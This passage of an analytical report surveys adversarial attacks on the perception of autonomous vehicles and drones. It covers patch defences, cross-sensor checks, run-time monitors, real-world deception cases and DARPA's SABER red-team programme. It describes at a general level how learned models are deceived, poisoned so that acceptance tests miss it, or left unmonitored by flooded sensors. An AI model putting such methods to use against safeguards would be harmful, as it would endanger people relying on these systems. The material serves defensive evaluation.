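Certified accuracy is also measured on clean test images, whereas an image from a vehicle in operation may already contain an undetected patch. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that masking methods of this type cannot certify an image if a patch has already changed the classifier's output. PatchCleanser may still recover the right label, but it cannot prove that the label is right. The method in *MRCert* provided such a proof for 35.1% of ImageNet images with patches 16 pixels wide.

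Certified defences guarantee protection only against patches that are small compared with those in published attacks. A patch covering 2.4% of an image is about 9 centimetres wide on a 60-centimetre sign that fills the frame. Cheng and colleagues' patch covered about a ninth of a vehicle's rear, and other attackers have altered a whole sign, shirt or umbrella. Most certificates also cover only one patch and protect a single label for the whole image. Zheng and colleagues tested two certified defences for object detectors, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker. Under an ordinary patch attack on one detector, these reached an average precision of about 0.69, compared with 0.87 for NutNet. An attack adapted to the defences might reverse that order.

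Actual patch attacks often do less damage than the certified worst case. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports tests of such attacks against defences certified to raise an alarm, in which the paper's own method stopped more than 80% of them. The gap between certified and observed protection was wider for traffic signs than for ImageNet.

*COMMIT* reports that camera-lidar fusion improved certified robustness to rotation by 53.23% over single-sensor models. This is encouraging for vehicles that appear at unusual angles, but the result doesn't cover a printed patch or a false laser signal.

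### When sensors disagree

A cross-sensor check compares what each sensor reports about the same place. Khan and colleagues found that research on road vehicles largely lacks defences that consider consistency between sensors, so few detection rates have been measured.

Suppose an unmanned vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second. Its camera reports a car 20 metres ahead, but its lidar records no points there and its radar no return. A lidar with beams two degrees apart, measuring every 0.2 degrees, would normally record about 50 points on the back of a car at that distance.

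The software should first check what the lidar recorded farther away in the same direction. Points on the road or trees behind the supposed car mean that the laser pulses passed through the place where the car should be. If the lidar has no points in that direction at all, something may be blocking or flooding it, and the software should treat its data as missing.

Suppose the lidar is working. To take invented figures, a car is really there in 10% of such situations, and the camera detects 90% of real cars and reports a false one in 2% of empty scenes. The lidar misses 5% of cars and the radar 10%, independently, and neither reports phantoms. The probability that the car is real is then

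(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.024

or about 2.4%. If an attacker hides 2% of real cars from both lidar and radar, it rises to about 11%. So the majority is probably right in both cases, but that doesn't settle what the vehicle should do. If a collision is 100 times as costly as a needless stop, braking is worthwhile whenever the probability exceeds about 1%.

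| Response | Gain | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the majority | A picture that fools only the camera cannot stop the vehicle | The vehicle hits any car that lidar and radar both miss |
| Brake | The vehicle stops before reaching a real car | Anyone who can fool the camera can stop the vehicle |
| Ask the operator | A person may recognise a picture or a reflection | The vehicle may arrive before the answer does |

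At 10 metres per second, with half a second of processing and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs about 13 metres to stop. It can therefore observe for another two-thirds of a second before it has to brake. If an operator takes two seconds to answer, the vehicle will have covered the whole 20 metres. Leaving aside processing time, it could wait for the answer and still stop only if it were travelling below about 7.6 metres per second. Slowing down immediately while collecting more data is therefore better than asking the operator without slowing down. At 15 metres per second, stopping takes about 26 metres, so the vehicle can only reduce the force of a collision.

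Needless stops are less dangerous for a supply vehicle on an empty road than for one under fire. An attacker can exploit whichever response the designers choose, so a test of the check should include both phantom and hidden cars.

Checking how an object changes over time can reveal a phantom that looks real at a single moment. If a vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second approaches a stationary car about 20 metres away, the car should be a metre nearer after a tenth of a second and look about 5% wider. A phantom that jumps or stays the same size fails this test, but one that moves plausibly may pass. In Hallyburton and colleagues' simulated attack on a tracker, the tracker accepted eight of ten successive false positions.

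Other defences check whether lidar points are physically plausible, for example whether a supposed car casts the empty "shadow" that a solid object should. Duke University reports that placing false points in line with a real car evaded three such defences (CARLO, SVF and ShadowCatcher), but gives no success rates. An independent measurement is harder to evade. Nagata and colleagues, for example, compared lidar positions with readings from an inertial unit, which the laser did not affect.

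### Protected sensors and safe controllers

Randomised pulse timing and pulse fingerprinting, which newer lidars use, don't reduce the recognition model's accuracy, but they may require new hardware. Tests by Sato and colleagues suggest that these defences work much better against phantom objects than against attacks that hide real ones.

Engineers add a run-time monitor on the assumption that some attacks will get through. A complex program drives the vehicle while the monitor, a much simpler program, checks that the vehicle obeys a safety rule, such as being able to stop before the nearest obstacle. If the vehicle breaks the rule, the monitor hands control to a basic program that only brakes or holds a safe course. Engineers can examine these simple programs far more thoroughly than a neural network.

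The monitor still needs trustworthy data. If it measures the distance to obstacles with the same lidar that an attacker has flooded, it may register an empty road and do nothing. A separate radar would help, as would a rule that treats missing data as a possible obstacle. A stricter rule causes more interruptions. A monitor that checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks would interrupt the vehicle about every 17 minutes. A sudden stop is also not always safe, especially for a drone in flight or some chemical processes.

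Few experiments have tested how such monitors perform under sensor attacks. Zhou, Wu and colleagues blurred images and falsified radar points in camera-radar systems. They proposed consistency checks and a controlled fallback for badly degraded sensors as future work, but did not test either.

### Is fusion itself a defence?

When one sensor is under attack, a fused system should, at a minimum, perform as well as the remaining sensors would alone. If it performs worse, fusion has given the attacker an advantage.

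Some systems fall below this standard, as BEVFusion-PKU did when Cheng and colleagues put a patch on the road. Unreliable data can have the same effect without an attacker. *Robust Fusion of Object-Level V2X for Learned 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes a detector that combines camera images with object data received by radio. On a detection score from 0 to 1, it reached 0.80 with good radio data but only 0.37 with very noisy data, while the camera alone scored 0.39. A version trained with more noise met the standard, scoring 0.53 in the noisy test, but it performed worse than the original with good data, scoring no more than 0.64.

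The experiments support fusion as a defence under four conditions:

- The attack leaves at least one relevant sensor intact. Adding a camera helped against Tu and colleagues' lidar attack, but not against an object that targeted both sensors.
- An intact sensor measures the quantity that the attacker falsifies. A camera can show that no car is in a given direction, but a single camera cannot reliably correct a false distance.
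- The software limits how far one sensor can change the result. The detectors that kept image features close to the objects resisted the patch on the road.
- The rule for combining detections suits the attacker's goal. Accepting an object from any sensor makes hiding harder and creating phantoms easier.

An intact sensor also needs a robust recognition model. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that recent lidar detectors were vulnerable to coordinated changes to the point cloud, even when detecting objects close to the vehicle. A designer who relies on lidar to correct the camera therefore has to test the lidar detector against attacks on lidar data as well.

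## What has been observed in wars, shipping, aviation and industry

Outside experiments, there is plenty of evidence that people deliberately interfere with sensors, but very little that they have deceived a learned model. Reports of both vary greatly in quality. Some come from official investigators, others from bloggers or companies with something to sell.

| Case | Effect | Deliberate? | Learned model deceived? |
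|---|---|---|---|
| GPS loss near Schiphol airport, 2026 | Air traffic control confirmed it | Probably, culprit unknown | No |
| Grounding of *MSC Antonia*, 2025 | Grounding certain, cause not | Suspected | No |
| Near grounding of *Rosco Poplar*, 2022 | Official investigators confirmed it | No, a malfunction | No |
| Tyres on Russian bombers, from 2023 | Unknown | Probably | Possibly |
| Striped Russian trucks, 2026 | Unknown | Yes, according to Russian bloggers | Possibly |
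| US Marines against a DARPA detector | All eight escaped detection, by one account | Yes, in a test | Yes |
| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | Analysis of the code revealed it | Yes | No |

### Aircraft without satellite navigation

Aviation has the best records. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, received 67% more reports of jamming and 193% more reports of GPS spoofing in 2025 than in 2023. More diligent reporting by crews may partly explain the rise. The Swiss aviation office gives this as a main reason for the growth in incident reports of all kinds since 2019, according to Watson's *Beinahe-Crashs und neue Gefahr aus Russland* (2026). IATA also collects flight data from airlines, which should depend less on crews' habits. IATA estimated 59 losses of GPS per 1,000 flights in 2025, compared with 31 in 2022, according to The Hitavada's *Rising GPS interference incidents a concern*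 (2025). Equipment faults also cause losses but are unlikely to explain a near doubling in three years.

Absolute numbers are much less certain. The United Nations' aviation agency counted 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, or about 1,700 a month, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026). The same article cites a working group's estimate of 41,000 spoofed flights in a single month. India's government counted 1,951 cases in the two years after its regulator made reporting compulsory, according to GPS World's *IATA sounds alarm over rising GNSS interference*.

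Latvia's air traffic service recorded 26 cases of GPS interference in 2022, 342 in 2023, 820 in 2024 and 1,276 in 2025, according to bb.lv's *В Латвии стало меньше помех GPS, но проблема по-прежнему остаётся масштабной* (2026). It recorded 510 in the first five months of 2026, 4.5% fewer than in the same period of 2025. The service believes the interference is probably connected with Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

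On the evening of 9 November 2026, aircraft over the Netherlands and neighbouring countries lost GPS for about 20 minutes. Analysts of tracking data put the number affected at about 50, according to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026), or about 80, according to UA.News' *GPS interference over the Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026). Only seven aircraft, all approaching Schiphol, reported problems to Dutch air traffic control, and the Belgian service received no reports. The interference disrupted approaches that rely on satellite navigation, but aircraft can also land using radio signals from the ground, and all seven landed safely.

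Dutch air traffic control considers jamming likely. One analyst placed the possible source in the North Sea, at a height consistent with a transmitter on a ship. Six Russian-flagged ships were in the wider area, but nobody has established that any of them was responsible.

Airliners seem to cope well with losing GPS. If IATA's estimated rate applied to all 38.7 million flights in 2025, aircraft lost GPS about 2.3 million times that year. There were 51 accidents of all kinds. The most common were tail strikes, landing gear problems, runway excursions and damage on the ground, and most of these have little to do with satellite navigation.

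That is good evidence about jamming, which leaves the receiver without a position, so the crew and the navigation software can detect the loss and switch to something else. It is weaker evidence about spoofing, because a spoofed receiver still reports a position and the fusion software may keep using it, as the car's did in Shen and colleagues' simulations. It also provides little evidence about a small drone with no pilot on board and no radio beam to land by.

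Latvian and Dutch authorities say that the interference did not endanger flights. However, GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026), from the US government's audit office, reports that attacks on aviation communications, including spoofing and jamming, have delayed flights and put safety at risk. Both assessments can be right, because a backup keeps the aircraft safe but leaves the crew with fewer alternatives if something else fails. Safety also depends on pilots and controllers. MD80.it's *EASA ed EUROCONTROL organizzano un workshop sul GNSS interference Action Plan europeo* (2026) reports that at a European workshop in July 2026 they discussed standard radio phrases and simulator training for interference, as well as better equipment.

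### Ships close to the shore

The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground near Jeddah on 10 May 2025. Windward, a shipping analytics company, concluded that GPS spoofing was the likely cause (Schuler, 2025, *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port*). Pole Star Global, a ship-tracking company, reached the same conclusion. The day before, ships in the Red Sea had reported hours of interference to UK Maritime Trade Operations, which monitors threats to shipping (gCaptain, 2025). The ship's owner has not publicly confirmed the cause (Inside GNSS, *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*).

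Ships broadcast the position that their satellite receiver gives them, so a false position in the tracking data suggests that something deceived the receiver, but it does not show that the crew steered by that position. Both companies also sell information about such risks, so they have some commercial interest in the explanation.

Windward counted more than 180 ships with GPS interference near Sudan in the first quarter of 2025 and reported that their apparent positions jumped by an average of 6,300 kilometres, up from 600 in the previous quarter. Inside GNSS gives 6,300 kilometres as the size of the largest jumps, which seems more plausible. A jump of that size is obvious to anyone looking at the chart. A slow error is more dangerous because the crew could mistake it for an ordinary current. If a ship's reported position drifts sideways by half a metre per second, about the speed of a one-knot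 current, it is 300 metres wrong after ten minutes. The crew would find the error if they compared the reported position with a radar measurement of the distance to the shore.

*Near grounding of Rosco Poplar* (2024), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), concerns a ship that came close to Bond Reef in Queensland on 4 May 2022. The ship's GPS malfunctioned, but no attacker was involved. An operator monitoring traffic from ashore saw an unusual grounding alert and judged it to be an error. The ATSB found that the pilot and crew did not receive a timely warning as a result. They had also been becoming less aware of the ship's situation because of poor communication on the bridge.

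The alert was genuine, but the malfunction made it look false. Spoofing could have the same effect, because a corrupted position makes genuine warnings look like glitches. Redundancy on a ship often depends on a person deciding which of two conflicting displays to believe.

None of these cases involved a learned model. Satellite receivers calculate their position from the timing of radio signals, and an attacker can falsify the result without knowing anything about machine learning.

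### Tyres on bombers

Satellite images from August 2023 show Russian Tu-95 bombers at Engels air base with tyres laid across their wings. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presents a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as confirmation that the tyres were meant to confuse these seekers.

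In the transcript of *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Moore called tyres on a plane's wings a "classic unclassified example" of something that makes many vision models struggle to recognise the plane. She was arguing that soldiers need to be able to retrain such models themselves, and in that passage she did not name Russia or give its motive. Her remark is evidence that tyres can confuse vision models, though she gave no error rates. It is only indirect evidence of what Russia intended.

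The explanation is still plausible. Ukraine had received Storm Shadow and SCALP-EG missiles, which use infrared cameras to find their targets, and Russia also painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels. But a missile that compares camera images with stored ones does not necessarily use a learned model. Some observers also thought the tyres might physically protect the aircraft from drones. An earlier War Zone article, *Russia really is using tires to protect its bombers from attack*, described the tactic's effectiveness as unknown. Neither article identifies a weapon that missed because of the tyres.

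### Stripes and decoys against drones

In late May 2026, photographs appeared of Russian supply trucks painted with black-and-white stripes. The intent behind the stripes is better documented than the intent behind the tyres. A Russian military blogger described the paint as an attempt to confuse the guidance of enemy drones, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026).

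The paint's effect has not been documented. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) reports that another Russian channel, Military Informant, doubted the paint would affect the algorithms now used in attack drones. A pro-Russian source has little reason to belittle a Russian measure, but the channel offered no data. Newdick's *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (2026) adds that infrared cameras may not register the pattern and that people still make the critical decisions for many drones. People can spot a striped truck more easily than a green one, so the paint can help only where software searches for targets without human help, and even there engineers could train the software to look for the stripes.

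Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin told RFE/RL that the paint makes a truck look unlike the images used to train a recognition model. Engineers would need thousands of pictures of painted trucks to retrain the model, and Russia could then change the pattern. He was describing a general weakness of learned models and did not test the models that Ukrainian drones use.

It is often unclear whether there was an AI model for the paint to deceive. In mid-2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet* described the AI in new drones as limited. Sidharth Kaushal, a naval expert quoted in RUSI's *Russia is painting dark stripes on its warships*, explained how stripes painted on a warship could instead mislead the person steering a sea drone.

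A Ukrainian ministry claims that its automatic recognition system can tell decoys from real equipment by their shape, surface texture and heat, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). The claim is plausible, but the ministry is an interested party, and its description of how the system works doesn't show how often it errs. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* also credits such software with countering decoys and camouflage, and adds that the models need constant new data from the battlefield.

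Decoys can be worthwhile even against a good recognition system. Suppose there are three decoys for every real truck, and the software accepts 90% of real trucks and 20% of decoys as targets. For every ten real trucks, it accepts nine trucks and six decoys, so 40% of attacks hit decoys.

### The Marines and the cardboard box

The clearest case of people deceiving a learned detector is a test in the United States. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes it in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), citing Phil Root of DARPA. According to Task & Purpose's summary, *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of Marines spent six days walking around in front of a robot so that engineers could train its software to detect people. On the seventh day, the Marines tried to touch the robot without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted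 for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

There is no doubt in this case that a learned model failed and that the Marines intended it to, but the evidence is an anecdote from one official, with no published data. The story doesn't include how often the robot detected Marines who approached it normally that day. DARPA told Business Insider that the robot was an early prototype, and that detection in the next experiment exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment (*Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box*, 2023). Scharre said that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023.

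The Marines planned their attack without a computer, but they knew that the software had mostly learned to recognise people walking, because they had supplied the training data themselves. An enemy would have to guess this, although it would not be a difficult guess. The detector was also easier to deceive because its task was to recognise people. Software that reported anything moving towards the robot would have noticed the box, but it would also have raised false alarms for animals and blowing branches.

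Ordinary camouflage sometimes worked too. AFCEA's *AI and Attack Radios Teach DARPA Unexpected Lessons* describes another experiment in the same programme, in which software on drones had to find Marines in different uniforms and surroundings. Some of the Marines blended into the background.

### False readings in industry

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of false readings in an industrial plant. It attacked controllers at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and made centrifuges run outside their safe limits, while operators' screens showed normal readings recorded earlier. Outside analysts estimate that Iran may have lost about 1,000 centrifuges. Researchers and journalists generally attribute the attack to the United States and Israel, although neither government has officially acknowledged it.

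This was a replay attack, a type that Erba and colleagues later tested against learned detectors. It deceived people and conventional control software. A sensor the malware couldn't reach could have shown that the machines were misbehaving, as untouched sensors often did in those tests.

False readings can do as much harm without an attacker. In December 2005, a gauge at the Buncefield fuel depot in England stuck while petrol was flowing into a tank. A separate switch that should have stopped the flow also failed, so the tank overflowed and the vapour exploded. If somebody had frozen the gauge's reading through the network, the control room would have seen the same thing.

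Attacks on learned industrial models are harder to find. None of the real-world evasion cases in NIST's taxonomy involves a factory or a power grid. Public incident databases are unlikely to fill this gap. The AI Incident Database, for example, relies mainly on news reports, which rarely cover a maintenance model's wrong predictions.

### What the lack of cases can prove

A successful attack becomes public only if somebody notices the failure, recognises that it was caused deliberately and reports it, and each of these steps is doubtful. If a drone flies past a truck painted with stripes to confuse it, there is no wreckage and perhaps no record, but if it hits the truck, there may be a video. Published footage can therefore show that the paint sometimes fails, but can hardly ever show that it works. Armies also have good reason to hide weaknesses in their own systems and methods that work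 against the enemy's.

As an illustration with invented figures, if victims noticed 20% of successful attacks, recognised a quarter of those as deliberate and published a fifth of the ones they recognised, only 1% of successful attacks would become public. If there had been 20 successful attacks, the chance that none became public would be 82%. With 500, it would be below 1%. The lack of public cases is therefore some evidence against widespread success, but almost none against occasional success.

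Cases may also be few because attackers have little need of adversarial machine learning. Jamming a radio link can stop many drones without any knowledge of their software. Tarpaulins, smoke and cardboard boxes are cheap. In industry, an intruder who has reached the controls can often use them directly. In December 2015, attackers in Ukraine did this to open circuit breakers, cutting off power to about 225,000 customers. A carefully computed pattern requires a good copy of the target model and may stop working when that model changes.

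This view fits the known cases well. The stripes, the tyres and the Marines' disguises all seem to rely on making an object look unfamiliar, and the reports contain no sign that anyone calculated them to fool a particular model. Learned models aren't necessarily safe, though, since crude methods may be enough to defeat them.

Attackers' needs also change with the defences they face. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) reports that jamming has led Ukrainian pilots to rely on onboard AI, and one pilot said that he could not have hit a distant target without it. As drones rely more on cameras for guidance, jamming becomes less effective and deceiving the camera becomes more useful. In industry, Stuxnet's makers falsified readings because they wanted the damage to go unnoticed, and in a plant with a learned detector they would have had to deceive that as well.

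The outcome may then depend on how quickly each side adapts. Gregory Allen of CSIS, speaking at the same event as Moore, cited a colleague's view that Russian tactics change every week. If a new paint scheme appeared every week and retraining took two days, the model would be out of date about 29% of the time. If retraining took six months, as in the case Moore warned about, the model would always be out of date.

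## Red-team exercises and shared test tools

In a red-team exercise, a group authorised to act as the adversary attacks a real machine on a test range. The organisers record every attempt, so they can count the attacks that failed and the successful ones that went unnoticed, which nobody counts in a war. Such exercises are expensive, and the US Department of Defense started by funding shared software that tests recognition models on stored data, which costs less.

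### Tools from the GARD programme

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme ran from about 2020 to 2024. It funded new defences for learned models and, separately, a group of evaluators who tried to break those defences. DARPA released the evaluators' tools to the public in December 2021.

Two Six Technologies built one of these tools, a testbed named Armory. The user writes a configuration file that names a dataset, a model, an attack with its settings, a defence and the scores to compute. Armory then runs the experiment in a container, a software package that fixes the version of every program the experiment uses. It outputs a file with the model's scores on the original and altered data and the size of the alteration.

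If a detector's mAP in one run is 0.60 on the original images and 0.25 on the altered ones, another laboratory can load the same configuration, change only the defence and see whether the 0.25 improves. Zheng et al. and Zhang et al. tested patch filters on different detectors, which made their results hard to compare, and a shared configuration would have avoided this problem.

Most of Armory's attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a Python library that IBM published in 2018 and gave to the Linux Foundation in 2020. It covers evasion, poisoning and model-copying attacks, and includes defences. On its own, the Toolbox produces altered inputs, such as an image file of a patch, but the user has to organise the scoring.

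APRICOT, a dataset from the research organisation MITRE, contains just over 1,000 photographs of 60 printed patches, each designed to make a detector report an object that was not there. Volunteers photographed the patches in public places at different distances and angles and in different light. Most datasets lack real printed patches under real light. But the patches in APRICOT are fixed, so researchers cannot use it to test how a defence would perform against an attacker who adapts to that defence.

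In 2024 DARPA began handing GARD's tools over to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a set of Python tools that exchange models and data in a common format. IBM contributed HEART, the Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which provides some of the Toolbox's attacks in that format. HEART produces altered images and the model's scores before and after the alteration. Kitware, a software company, contributed a tool that simulates natural problems such as blur and haze, so a tester can compare the effects of an attack and bad weather on the same model.

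Some of the tools are more current than others. Two Six moved its work from the original Armory to a version that other Python programs can call, and the original is now mainly a record of GARD's tests. The Toolbox's developers were still publishing new versions in 2025. HEART depends on continued Pentagon funding. APRICOT's photographs remain usable, but the patches in them target detectors from before 2020. The age of an attack library matters because a defence can withstand every attack in it and still fail against one published last month.

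All these tools work on data inside a computer, so they measure the model's error but not delivery, tracking or planning. Bastian told bidders in 2025 that no adequate tools existed for red-teaming AI in operation, on a slide that linked to the Toolbox and to Counterfit, a similar tool from Microsoft.

### SABER's teams and exercises

SABER, the DARPA programme that Bastian manages, is meant to supply evidence from vehicles in the field. Its red team combines physical objects, adversarial AI, cyberattacks and electronic warfare. Bastian hypothesises that a red team with the latest techniques can assess military AI more effectively than one without them. The targets are autonomous ground vehicles and drones that DARPA expects could enter service within one to three years.

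Three kinds of team take part, according to the solicitation for Bastian's programme. Blue teams, which are existing government research groups, provide the vehicles and support the experiments. Companies develop the attack techniques, and one of them combines everything into a single toolkit. A government team, which may include national laboratories and university research centres, chooses the attacks and carries them out. The companies and this government team form the red team.

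The government team also designs the exercises and evaluates the results, so it helps grade a red team it belongs to. The solicitation describes the programme's main score as a more direct measure of the government team than of the companies. An outside referee would make a good score more convincing.

SABER lasts 24 months and includes eight experiments:

| Months | Activity | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
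| 1–4 | Preparation | None |
| 5–13 | Exercise with a ground vehicle | Months 5, 7, 10 and 13 |
| 14–22 | Exercise with a drone | Months 14, 16, 19 and 22 |
| 23–24 | Documentation of methods and lessons | None |

In the first experiment of each exercise, the red team uses only existing techniques to provide a baseline. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), each experiment lasts at least seven days. That gives at least 56 days of testing in two years.

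In the first exercise, a ground vehicle drives across difficult terrain to a goal, and the red team tries to lower its average speed by interfering with its perception. One bidder assumed the vehicle would come from RACER, DARPA's programme for fast off-road driving, and DARPA's answer neither confirmed nor corrected this. If the bidder was right, the vehicle probably resembles the buggy that X-Racer drives. DARPA has since ended RACER with an eighth experiment, at Fort Irwin in California.

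The second exercise uses a rotary-wing drone on reconnaissance or strike missions. The blue team gives the drone autonomy so that it can finish its mission after jamming has cut off its operator. The red team then tries to mislead the perception this autonomy depends on. The drone probably has only ordinary and thermal cameras, so there are fewer ways to cross-check its sensors than on the ground vehicle.

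Bastian chose two systems that differ in viewpoint, lighting, sensors and movement. For instance, a ground vehicle follows fairly predictable paths, while a drone can approach from any direction. He infers that methods that work on both should also apply to new battlefield systems. Two vehicles are weak evidence for that, especially since attacks often transfer poorly even between models that do the same task.

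### What the red team may do

In DARPA's SABER programme, the red team has to attack the learned components. It may break into a computer to steal a model's parameters, or alter sensor data so that the vehicle steers wrongly. It is not allowed to take over the steering directly or launch cyberattacks on the blue team's command posts. An enemy would not follow these rules, so SABER's results will show only the danger that the learned components add, which is less than the total danger to the vehicle.

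DARPA plans to vary what the red team knows, with white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. It does not define hidden-box access, but a bidder called it "no box", so presumably the attacker cannot even query the model. The solicitation for Bastian's programme rules out handing over passwords, planted backdoors or model parameters before an attack. The red team must obtain its own access in those tests, and that effort counts as part of the attack.

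The comparison between access levels could be one of SABER's most useful results. Suppose a white-box attack halves the vehicle's speed and a hidden-box attack lowers it by 5%. Much of the vehicle's safety would then depend on secrecy, and that protection would be lost if an enemy captured a vehicle.

The red team can also target retraining, because each exercise includes a working copy of the system that updates the model. The solicitation gives the example of poisoned data that weakens a model in one kind of environment but does not affect its performance on test ranges. A normal acceptance test would not detect this. DARPA does not guarantee that the blue team will train on the poisoned data, which makes the exercise more realistic but may leave few results to analyse.

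Bidders also asked whether defeating a single sensor would be enough. DARPA answered that the red team would have to consider effects on several sensors. DARPA also intends to test how noticeable attacks are and to assess how they affect a human supervisor's decisions. Few published experiments have measured that effect.

SABER covers only discriminative models, which interpret data, for example by labelling an object. It excludes generative models, which produce text or images, because DARPA expects discriminative models to become common in military systems sooner. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian added that industry was already red-teaming large language models but paid little attention to older kinds of machine learning in battlefield systems. The restriction keeps the programme manageable, but it leaves out vision-language models that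 help plan routes and might follow a false instruction on a sign.

The red team will give the blue teams feedback, but DARPA also does not fund SABER to make the vehicles more robust. The exercises may therefore uncover a weakness without showing whether a repair would work against an attacker who knew about the repair. If a blue team repairs its vehicle between experiments anyway, the red team's score may fall even though its methods have improved.

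### Ranges for electronic warfare

Bastian told bidders that the Department of Defense had no testing ground where red teams could combine cyber, physical and digital attacks on AI. Ranges for electronic warfare alone do exist. In Norway, public agencies jam and spoof satellite signals on the island of Andøya every September, in an event called Jammertest. Companies and armed forces bring receivers, vehicles and drones to test how well they work under this interference.

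The organisers publish a plan of the transmissions beforehand, so participants can match each error to a known signal and repeat the test after changing their equipment. This makes the test a good way to find out whether a receiver recognises spoofing. It imitates an enemy less well, because the transmitter follows the plan whatever the receiver does. SABER's red team can change its approach after seeing how the vehicle responds, but if it changes the signal and its timing together, the organisers may not be able to tell which change mattered.

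### Contracts and results so far

Three awards are public, worth up to about $12.6 million in total. An award notice for Bastian's programme lists a $3,888,370 contract with BAE Systems, dated 1 February 2026. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026), a page of federal contract data, lists a two-year contract with Lockheed Martin that starts on the same date and is worth up to $4,699,075. It also records 51 bids. In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests with Scientific Systems Company.

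Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported that DARPA might award more contracts. No company appears to have been publicly named to combine the techniques into a toolkit. SABER funds attack and assessment, although the magazine's headline and Kitware's announcement both present the work as protection for military AI.

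DARPA had expected to start in November 2025. If the 24 months began with the February contracts instead, the ground-vehicle exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027, and three of its four experiments were due by the end of November 2026. No SABER experiment results appear to have become public by December 2026.

The lack of published results is not evidence for or against the vehicles, because SABER is a Secret-level programme and participants need DARPA's approval before they publish anything. The Pentagon's operational test office and US Cyber Command are among the intended users of its methods, so results could influence military testing without being made public.

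### How DARPA scores the red team

Bastian defines the red team's effectiveness, R, with two formulas:

P = N/B

R = 1 / (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

B is the vehicle's performance without an attack, and N is its performance under attack. T and C are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, scaled between 0 and 1. The weights θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ add up to 1. The red team can raise R by reducing the vehicle's performance, or by working faster or more cheaply. DARPA wants R to exceed the baseline by 10% in the second experiment, 20% in the third and 40% in the fourth.

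To take invented figures, suppose the ground vehicle averages 10 metres per second undisturbed and 6 under attack, so P is 0.6. With T = 0.5, C = 0.4 and weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25,

R = 1 / (0.3 + 0.125 + 0.1) = 1.90

In a later experiment, the red team slows the vehicle to 4.5 metres per second and needs less time, so P is 0.45 and T is 0.4. R rises to 1/0.425 = 2.35, which is 24% above the baseline. This meets the target for the third experiment but not the fourth.

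The red team could also have met the 20% target without a stronger attack:

| Attack | P | T | C | R | Change in R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.90 | – |
| Stronger and faster | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.35 | +24% |
| Same effect, half the time and cost | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 2.42 | +27% |
| Weaker but much cheaper and faster | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.50 | +31% |
| No effect, no time, no cost | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | +5% |

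With these weights, a red team that did nothing would beat the baseline. A larger weight on P or a minimum required effect would prevent this. Bastian's chart shows a boundary of feasible attacks but gives no minimum effect. Cheap attacks matter in war, and according to the solicitation, DARPA wants to see a range of possible trade-offs. P, T and C show these trade-offs better separately than combined in R.

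Average speed also favours attacks that stop the vehicle over attacks that make it crash. A phantom truck makes the vehicle stop, which lowers P immediately. An attack that hides a real truck is more dangerous but may leave the speed unchanged until the collision. To score such an attack fairly, the organisers would have to count the time lost after a crash or report collisions separately.

For the drone, the slides contain what looks like a mistake. Bastian lists the mission success rate as B and the mission failure rate as N. Suppose the drone completes 80% of its missions undisturbed, with T and C as in the baseline. The score then depends on which rate goes into N:

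| Missions completed under attack | P and R with success rate as N | P and R with failure rate as N |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | P = 0.50, R = 2.11 | P = 0.75, R = 1.67 |
| 10% | P = 0.125, R = 3.48 | P = 1.125, R = 1.27 |

Using the failure rate gives the more damaging attack the lower score and allows P to exceed 1. The solicitation for Bastian's programme, dated the same day as the slides, defines P as the ratio of one performance measure with and without an attack, and limits it to between 0 and 1. That definition requires the success rate in both places, so DARPA probably uses the success rate.

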